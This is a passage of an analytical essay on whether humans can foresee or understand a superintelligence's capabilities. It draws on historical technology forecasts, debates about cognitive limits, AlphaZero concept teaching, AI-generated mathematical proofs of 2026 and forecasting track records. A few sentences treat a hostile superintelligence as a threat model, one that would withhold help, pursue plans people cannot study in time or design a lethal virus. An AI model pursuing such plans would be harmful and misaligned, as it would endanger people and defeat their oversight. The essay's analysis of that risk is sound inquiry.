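In the same list, Watkins predicted that the letters C, X and Q would disappear from the alphabet and that mosquitoes and houseflies would be practically exterminated. He expected Americans to live to fifty by 2000. According to the blogger's figures, life expectancy was already about 47 when Watkins wrote, and it rose to 77.

Watkins often foresaw what a technology would do but was wrong about how it would work. He predicted that kitchens would deliver cooked meals to people's homes "in pneumatic tubes or automobile wagons", and only the wagons caught on. He expected ships to cross the Atlantic in two days on runners, with jets of air underneath to reduce friction. He predicted nothing like the computers that a router connects.

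His record also looks better than a typical forecaster's because we remember him for his successes. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) chose him as a forecaster worth remembering, and noted that people soon forget most of the predictions made each new year. Fahie likewise selected people who had worked on wireless telegraphy, so his history shows that the idea was around by 1850, but not how many physicists took it seriously.

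### Which limits were right

A physicist in 1850 would also have had opinions about what was impossible. Steinheil argued that the effect of an electric current in the ground falls off with the square of the distance, so even a very powerful source would do almost nothing 50 feet away. He thought an instrument as sensitive to electricity as the eye is to light could overcome this, but he considered it improbable that anyone would ever have one.

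Steinheil was right that distance weakens a signal. Crookes gave the same inverse-square law for radio waves that spread out in all directions, and this weakening is one reason a router works badly at the far end of the garden. But Steinheil was wrong about the instrument, and Fahie added a footnote to his remark saying that Hertz had since provided an "electric eye".

The conservation of energy would have been more useful to our physicist, who could have correctly predicted from it that a router would need a source of power. But even a correct law can lead to a wrong conclusion about what is possible. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, Clarke's scientist of 1890 reasons that the energy in the uranium story has to come from somewhere. He considers chemical reactions, batteries, springs, compressed gas and flywheels, finds none of them in two lumps of metal, and decides that the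 story must be nonsense. The energy comes from the atomic nucleus, which nobody in 1890 had heard of.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte made a similar mistake in 1835. He wrote that astronomers could work out the distances and motions of the stars but would never know what they were made of. He did not know that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in a star's light. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen began using these patterns to identify elements.

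Having the relevant facts did not always help. Watkins reported that airships would never compete with surface transport for passengers or freight, and the Wright brothers flew three years later. Clarke calls this kind of error a failure of nerve, because the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Fahie had two years of results from Marconi's system when he wrote in 1899 that experiment had reduced wireless to "small practical" proportions. He told investors in the old telegraph companies that they could sleep in peace for a long time yet. He had treated what wireless had achieved so far as the limit of what it could do, but in December 1901 Marconi reported receiving a signal from across the Atlantic.

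The physicist would also have missed at least one real limit. In 1834 Wheatstone had measured the speed of electricity in a wire as 288,000 miles per second, about one and a half times the speed of light. Physicists learned that no signal can travel faster than light only with Albert Einstein's work of 1905.

Steinheil, Comte and Clarke's scientist all made the same mistake. Each found that none of the methods or sources he knew about would work, and concluded that there were no others. Limits that followed directly from a general law did better, since the conservation of energy applies to every possible source, including those nobody has found. But some general laws have needed correction. Chemists in 1850 were just as sure that mass is conserved, and fission turns a little of it into energy.

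Nobody in 1850 could have foreseen how a wireless router works, because it depends on facts that nobody had discovered. But people could foresee wireless communication, and some were already attempting it. They could also have stated some of its limits correctly. Whether we are in a better position today depends partly on how much physics is still undiscovered. It is also an open question how much a case about technology can tell us about AI.

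## The difference between lacking knowledge and lacking capacity

A physicist from 1850 could not have foreseen how a router works but could have learned it. Human brains have hardly changed since then, and universities teach Maxwell's equations and quantum mechanics in a few years to students who start out knowing less physics than that physicist did. A chimpanzee will never understand how a router works, no matter how good its teacher is.

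The physicist lacks knowledge, while the chimpanzee lacks capacity. People who call superintelligence unknowable often use both comparisons as if they differed only in degree. The physicist's case supports the claim that we cannot foresee what a superintelligence will do. Only the chimpanzee's case supports the much stronger claim that we could never understand what it did, even if it were patiently explained to us afterwards.

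### Animal analogies

In Wait But Why, Tim Urban distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. He argues that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not work out in a decade how to assemble an intricate model with custom tools, because it lacks the capacity for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. He thinks a machine near the top of his staircase of intelligence levels would be as far above us as we are above ants, and could try for years to teach us the simplest part of what it knows without succeeding.

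Chimpanzees show that some minds cannot learn some things. The best reason to think humans have similar limits is that we are also apes, with brains about three times as large as theirs. Evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had become able to understand everything by the time we asked whether they could.

However, some abilities arrive all at once. A pocket calculator can do only the operations its makers built in. A machine that can also store instructions, and use earlier results to determine which to follow next, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Humans might have crossed a similar threshold that chimpanzees did not.

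A creature that lacks capacity can still make some predictions. Hal Finney's butterfly flees from people without understanding anything about them.

### Whether some things are beyond human understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the pessimistic view precise in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so other minds may grasp things that humans cannot.

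McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and we know the brain through our senses, which reveal only more matter. He argued that neither introspection nor the senses could ever lead us to the property that connects the brain to consciousness, although that property might be an ordinary part of nature and easy for a different kind of mind to understand.

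Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, replied that monkeys cannot understand questions about electrons either, so they are never puzzled by the answers. Humans can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. I think this weakens the comparison with monkeys but does not refute McGinn, because a question can be much easier to understand than its answer. A bright ten-year-old can understand what Fermat's last theorem says, but most adults will never follow the proof.

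The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that we can understand anything any mind can. He was partly answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He compares belief in any deeper limit to belief in the supernatural. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argues, in posts that Noahpinion quotes, that machines have advantages such as perfect recall and unlimited working memory, but people can get most of these from external tools.

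The main reply to Deutsch is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers letters in Chinese by following English instructions for manipulating the characters. His correspondents think he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Similarly, a laptop with enough memory can run any program, but that alone doesn't make it understand quantum theory. Deutsch therefore also has to claim that human minds already have whatever it takes to turn computation into understanding.

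An intermediate view, between McGinn's and Deutsch's, is that a person could follow every step of a superintelligence's reasoning with pen and paper but never grasp the whole. The best argument for this view is the amount of work involved. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. At one per second, a person would need more than six thousand years to do the same arithmetic, and finishing it would not give them insight into the reasoning.

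Mathematicians have faced a mild version of this limit since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody keeps all the cases in mind.

Better concepts can make a long argument short. Long multiplication is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals, and a chess master sees a few familiar patterns where a beginner sees thirty separate pieces. But this only helps if a short version exists, and some truths may have no explanation that a person could understand.

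### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess programs already play far better than people, so researchers can test whether people can learn from them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded the numbers inside its neural network along the line it preferred and along worse lines, then searched for patterns that distinguished the two, treating each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not seem to know it, trained that version on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked how it did on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.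 The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because grandmasters' games captured those patterns about as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

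| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

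So the best human players were missing some ideas that they could learn from examples. But the study gives little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's ideas humans could never learn, because the researchers had thrown out every idea that an earlier version of AlphaZero failed to learn. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. For comparison, the researchers had trained some of the student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the human study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, had no such control. The researchers also found it hard to describe exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, so a grandmaster may have learned to find the moves without being able to explain the idea behind them.

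### How far people understand the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. In the proof language Lean, the author writes out every step and a program checks that each one follows from the earlier ones. A person could check every line of such a proof and still not understand why the theorem is true.

Experts now sometimes accept results on this basis. Henry Yuen proved a theorem in 2016, and its exponential version had long been one of his favourite open problems. When an AI proof of that version appeared, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct, and he mentioned a reported Lean version.

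In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it magnifies small volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another rule of the same kind can undo the first. Alpöge's rule turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

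f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. You can check the three points by hand in a few minutes without learning why such a map exists.

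*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with using AI to find a geometric explanation within a day. In algebraic terms, the central idea is that a linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and three different pairs give the same typical cubic because any of its three roots can supply the linear factor. The hard part is to show that the space of all linear-quadratic pairs, after you remove certain surfaces, is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

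The mathematician Terence Tao then wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, in which he tried to rely on as few "miracles" as possible, but a few remained. By August mathematicians could produce more counterexamples on purpose. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) gives a general method whose first case is Alpöge's rule.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture took longer to prove and is harder to explain. It concerns polynomials in many yes-or-no inputs whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is the average squared change in the value when you flip that input. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that if a polynomial p has degree d and variance Var(p), at least one input has influence of at least

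(Var(p) / d)⁷

So unless p is nearly constant or has a very high degree, at least one variable noticeably affects its value, however many variables there are. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm consults its input. An ordinary computer can approximate that probability for most inputs by looking up the most influential variable, fixing its value and repeating.

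David Turturean's research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, wrote its first complete proof on the third day. The proof assigns weights to the inputs so that any large change in the polynomial p requires flipping inputs with a large total weight. People had already shown that low-degree polynomials need little total weight. The new step shows that if little weight is enough everywhere, at least one input must be influential.

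Four theorists studied the proof before its release and explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They divided it into four main steps, related each to earlier work, and gave a simpler version with a weaker bound. This is good evidence that they understood the proof, since they had to know which parts they could simplify. But some of the proof remains opaque. One step proves that a certain way of pairing up points exists without showing how to build it, and Turturean lists a direct construction as an open problem. Scott Aaronson, who helped pose the conjecture, accepts the proof without fully understanding it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

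The nearest thing to a checked proof that nobody understood came in October, when OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture says, roughly, that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations in a certain kind of system, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs (post collected with Aaronson (2026), *Podcast about the Topic*). His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, described the construction at the centre of the proof as "some alien craziness".

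Moshkovitz then spent nearly all her time on it, working with an AI model and with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By 30 October she had given two talks on the proof and could identify its main innovation, a new kind of code. If one famous proof took leading experts weeks, probably no one has read some of the less famous ones carefully. But that would be due to a shortage of readers, and it is far too early to say that humans will never be able to understand any particular one of these proofs.

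### Help from AI, and help from human mathematics

AI helped people understand all three results. Jiang used it to find his explanation, Moshkovitz used it to read a badly written proof, and Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models. A superintelligence that wanted to defeat us would have no reason to give us this help.

Developers also trained these models on human writing, which probably makes the models' proofs easier for us to follow. Turturean's system found several human theorems in the literature and began trying to extend them before it proposed any of the main statements in its proof. A system that developed its own mathematics might produce proofs that don't start from anything we recognise.

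AlphaZero is some evidence against this worry. It trained without any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. Perhaps anyone who gets good at chess needs some of the same ideas. But people invented chess, and its rules fit on a page, so a system that learned about the whole world for itself might have much less in common with us.

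Even if people can understand a result, they may not have been able to foresee it. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) started from the expression x + x²y, extended it in the simplest way its author could think of, and arrived at essentially Alpöge's rule. Mathematicians had the necessary algebra and the capacity to follow it all along, but nobody had found the rule in 87 years. On the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, two researchers had proposed a plan whose main step turned out to be false as stated.

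Moshkovitz and her colleagues needed about three weeks to understand a proof that they had in full. People trying to stop a hostile plan would not have the plan to study, and they might have less time.

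## How much an analogy with past technology can support

Written out in steps, the argument from analogy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People in 1850 could not foresee the wireless router.
2. A superintelligence will be at least as far ahead of people today as people today are of people in 1850.
3. So people today cannot foresee what a superintelligence will be able to do.

The first premise is true of how a router works, although people had been trying to telegraph without wires since before 1850. The second is harder to assess because it leaves "ahead" undefined. People today are ahead of people in 1850 mainly because they know more, while a superintelligence would be ahead of people today because it thinks better.

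### What makes an analogy work

An argument from analogy concludes that two things known to be alike in some ways are probably alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of why counting similarities isn't enough. Two swans can be the same colour, just as two lines can be the same length, and both relations follow the same logical rules. If one swan is the same colour as a second, and the second is the same colour as a third, then the first is the same colour as the third, and the same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

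The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two things being compared must share observable features, and those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. The new case must also not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's 2010 version is looser. It requires a clear connection of some kind in the familiar case, and no known difference that would break that connection in the new one.

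Benjamin Franklin's prediction that pointed metal rods would attract lightning passes Bartha's test but not Hesse's. Franklin knew that points attracted electricity in the laboratory, and he listed twelve properties that electricity shared with lightning, but he did not know what caused the attraction or the shared properties. The philosopher Thomas Reid used a weaker analogy in 1785, when he argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun as the earth does and some have moons. He had little reason to think that orbits and moons have much to do with life.

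People in 1850 failed to foresee the router mainly because nobody had discovered the facts it depends on.

A new superintelligence would start with the facts in its training data, nearly all of which somebody already knows. We would be in the position of the physicist in 1850 only after it had discovered important things that we don't know. It might well do so, but thinking better than we do doesn't guarantee it.

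A superintelligence could also surprise us without discovering anything new about the physical world. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that he never thought he would see this in his lifetime, yet the proof uses many ideas that people had already toyed with. Mathematicians had missed the proof much as a chess player misses a good move, by not searching far enough. Chess and mathematics are better evidence for this kind of surprise than the router.

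Yudkowsky and Soares' comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army does better on Bartha's first condition, because we understand how better weapons win battles. It also leads to the right kind of prediction, since a cavalry officer who had never heard of a machine gun could still expect to lose to an army from two centuries later. But the modern army already has its weapons, while a newly built superintelligence would have to acquire them. People who disagree about the danger also disagree about how hard that would be, and the comparison can't settle that question.

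An analogy supports a weak conclusion better than a strong one. The router example makes it plausible that a system which kept discovering new facts would eventually build things whose workings nobody today could guess. But the example is poor evidence that we can foresee nothing about such a system, because people in 1850 could have foreseen some things about a router.

### Failed dreams, many inventors and imagined feats

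The router is also an example picked from inventions that succeeded. People hoped for machines that would run forever without fuel and for chemical recipes that would turn lead into gold, and neither ever worked. By 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences had seen so many designs for perpetual-motion machines that it refused to examine any more. Someone who predicted then that inventors would eventually build such a machine, because future inventors would do things that seemed impossible, would have been wrong.

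These failures don't affect the modest conclusion that people sometimes fail to foresee an invention, because the router alone is enough to establish it. They do matter for the stronger claim that a superintelligence may well manage some feat because experts call it impossible. To know how likely that is, you would have to list the feats that experts once called impossible and count how many were later achieved.

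Even counting how many past dreams turned out to be possible would be difficult. The alchemists' dream of making gold could be counted either way, because their method could not have worked but gold can be made from other metals. In 1980 physicists used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold.

Another objection is that no single mind invented the router. Millions of people contributed over several generations, including miners and glassmakers as well as physicists, so the router is weak evidence of what one mind could do. The usual reply is that a superintelligence need not work as one mind, because its owners (or the system itself) could run many copies. OpenAI has already done something similar. It had groups of AI agents try different approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and passed the best ideas from group to group. The agents sent 2.7 million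 messages and found the answer about 88 hours after the first of them started.

This is a good reply for mathematics, where the agents only had to think. The people who made the router possible also had to run experiments and build chip factories. Faster thinking might have let them run fewer experiments, but it would not have made each one finish sooner.

The strongest objection to the argument is that it supports every imagined feat equally, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Someone could argue that because nobody in 1850 foresaw the router, a superintelligence might be able to design a virus that kills everyone. By the same reasoning, it might be able to travel faster than light, or the people defending themselves against it might be able to invent a weapon that nobody foresees.

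Someone who uses the argument could accept this and say they only want people to be less sure about what AI can't do, which is reasonable. But then the reasons for worrying more about a virus than about faster-than-light travel have to come from biology and physics, not from the router analogy.

### How scored predictions have done

We also can't estimate from a single example how often people fail to foresee technology. For that we need a set of predictions chosen without regard to whether they came true.

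Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, worked with the research group Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He picked them because they had thought hard about the future, had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, and were not famous merely for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, counted only the predictions they had made in nonfiction and found that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

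Some professional futurists have done much worse. Dan Luu rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3% accurate. He says Kaku relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology and treated both as cures for everything. Luu found the predictions of another futurist, John Naisbitt, too vague to score.

Military forecasters did better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast earned a full point if, by 2020, anyone in the world had finished and tested the predicted system, offered it for sale or used it in the field, even experimentally. Partly true forecasts earned a fraction of a point. The average score was 0.76.

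The forecasters were better at predicting information technology than weapons and vehicles. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95, while those about weapons aimed at visible targets averaged 0.50. Of the 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and communication, 36 were at least half right, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical technology. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Richard Albright that found a similar difference in 1967 forecasts about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Albright suggested this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

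These scores depend heavily on the rules. Kott and Perconti gave full credit to a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020. In a study they mention by Fye and colleagues, the error in the predicted year could be no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, an event predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. Only 14% of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead passed this test.

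Kott and Perconti also scored only the forecasts people made, not the technologies they failed to forecast. They call this a profound limitation, and it matters even more for the router. Someone in 1850 who predicted only faster trains and longer telegraph lines would have scored perfectly without thinking of radio. The military record is good evidence that people can foresee a lot about technology twenty or thirty years ahead, but it doesn't measure how much they miss.

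### Forecasts of AI before 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

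An event with a probability of 2.3% does sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. But both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four mistakes are related, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably make all of them.

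The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Individual forecasters did no better overall than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

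Mathematics in 2026 was a bigger surprise. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

People had been forecasting such a result for years. VentureBeat reported on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes one from December 2024. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus answered several versions of the question, including Metaculus (2021) and *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives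 an estimate that superforecasters made in late 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions and older forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI solves a problem like these in 27 years | VentureBeat |
| December 2024 | over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves one in about 2054 | Todd |
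| October 2025 | 61 Metaculus users | someone solves the next one in July 2030 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | AI solves one alone, with a journal publication, in December 2035 | Metaculus |
| Late 2026 | superforecasters | 10% chance that another one falls by the end of the year | Understanding AI |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Riemann hypothesis "maybe 2050" | Mowshowitz |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | Mowshowitz |

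The AI researchers' estimate moved from about 2050 to about 2054 between the first two surveys, although AI improved a great deal in that time. Tao gave his date 35 days before the proof, after AI had already solved Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other problems.

Some of these forecasts look worse than they are because of how the question was worded. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by certain dates. The median expert said about 20% by 2030. But a solution counted only once the Clay institute had recognised it, which takes at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland gave 40% for 2030 but, for this reason, only 2% for 2027, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Similarly, 12 Metaculus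 users predicted a disproof of the Navier–Stokes conjecture in 2081, but anyone who believed the conjecture would have given a very late date however fast they expected AI to improve.

Experts also disagreed with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the same panel, a quarter put the chance by 2040 at 81% or higher and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. On Metaculus, 230 people answered isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and in November 2025 they put the chance at 38%.

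Benjamin Todd expected faster progress than most people but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. He thinks he was wrong to assume that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again, and that he also misread the early scores. When a score is growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so small gains at the bottom of the scale can mean that large ones are close.

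A few people did get it right. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. He was close on the date but wrong about the company. Mowshowitz credits Matt Schwartz, who bet $200 in December 2024 that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. He also found a short story, posted in July, that named the date almost exactly. In the same story, Gödel's theorems, proved in the 1930s, collapse the following February. When thousands of people write about the future, a few will hit the right date by luck, so we can learn little from the hits unless we also count the misses.

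### The opposite error

Earlier forecasters of AI mostly expected too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, almost forty years later. The theorem took about as long, if we count as important the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that a computer settled in 1996. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they were still nowhere near it. People often quote Simon because he was so wrong, so he isn't representative of forecasters, just as the router isn't representative of inventions.

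Some recent forecasts were also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

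A surprise can also make people overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, betting-market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

No single correction therefore works for all technology forecasts. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected too much of AI too soon, while those in the early 2020s mostly expected too little. In the same years, forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. The 2022 tournament also doesn't help us decide whom to believe about the long run, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought human extinction was.

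Most of the errors about AI were also errors about when something would happen. Tao thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was decades away, but he did not think it was impossible, and mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true. Their surprise is a good reason to distrust anyone who says a feat is far off, but a much weaker reason to think a superintelligence could do something that, as far as anyone knows, is impossible.

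## The argument from unknown upper limits

Someone who thinks a superintelligence might do what now looks impossible usually relies on a different argument, which needs no history of inventions or forecasts:

1. Nobody knows the most that intelligence could achieve.
2. What nobody knows to be impossible may be possible.
3. So nobody can rule out any particular feat.

Even some sceptics accept the first premise. Maciej Cegłowski, who mocks the fear of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), thinks intelligence probably has some natural limit but sees no reason to believe humans are near it. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows how to find out. He points out that before there were engines, people might have thought nothing could outrun a cheetah, but a motorcycle can, even though evolution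 had no direct way to produce one.

The second premise is true if "may be possible" means "is possible for all anyone knows". If you haven't looked at the timetable, there may be a train at 9:15 in that sense, but that is no evidence that there is one. Some things that are possible for all anyone knows also exclude each other. For example, nobody has ruled out designing a cipher with a short key that no computer could break in a century, or writing a program that breaks every short-key cipher in a minute. They can't both be possible, so even a superintelligence couldn't do everything that people have failed to rule out.

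### Where the argument goes too far

The conclusion is too strong, because people can know a limit on one task without knowing the limit on intelligence in general. Nobody knows the fastest time in which a human could run a mile, but it is more than ten seconds. Similarly, no machine will beat a careful adult at tic-tac-toe, however intelligent it is.

You don't know how clever a mind could be, but this only means that you can't dismiss a feat just by saying no mind could be clever enough for it. To rule the feat out, you need an upper bound on that feat in particular, which might come from a law of physics, a theorem, or a shortage of time or materials.

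One way people take the argument too far is by concluding that there is no limit because the limit is unknown. An unknown limit can still be low. The first premise is equally consistent with Cegłowski's factor of two and his factor of sixty thousand.

It is also a mistake to go from "possible for all we know" to "likely". A sealed box at an auction might contain a diamond, but that doesn't make it worth the price of a diamond. To bid sensibly, you would want to know who packed it and what was in the other boxes.

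### The chance that a bound is wrong

The argument works better against someone who claims to be certain that a feat is impossible. Suppose a physicist calculates that some feat X has a probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of X only if the physicist's argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

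P(X) = P(X | A sound) P(A sound) + P(X | A unsound) P(A unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 100 chance of X if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The answer is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the physicist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. It would be almost the same if the physicist had called X impossible, since that only replaces 10⁻⁹ with zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Once the first term is that small, reducing it further has almost no effect on the total, and lowering the total requires reducing the chance of error or its consequences.

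To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of error, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a law that people have tested for centuries deserves more trust than a single paper.

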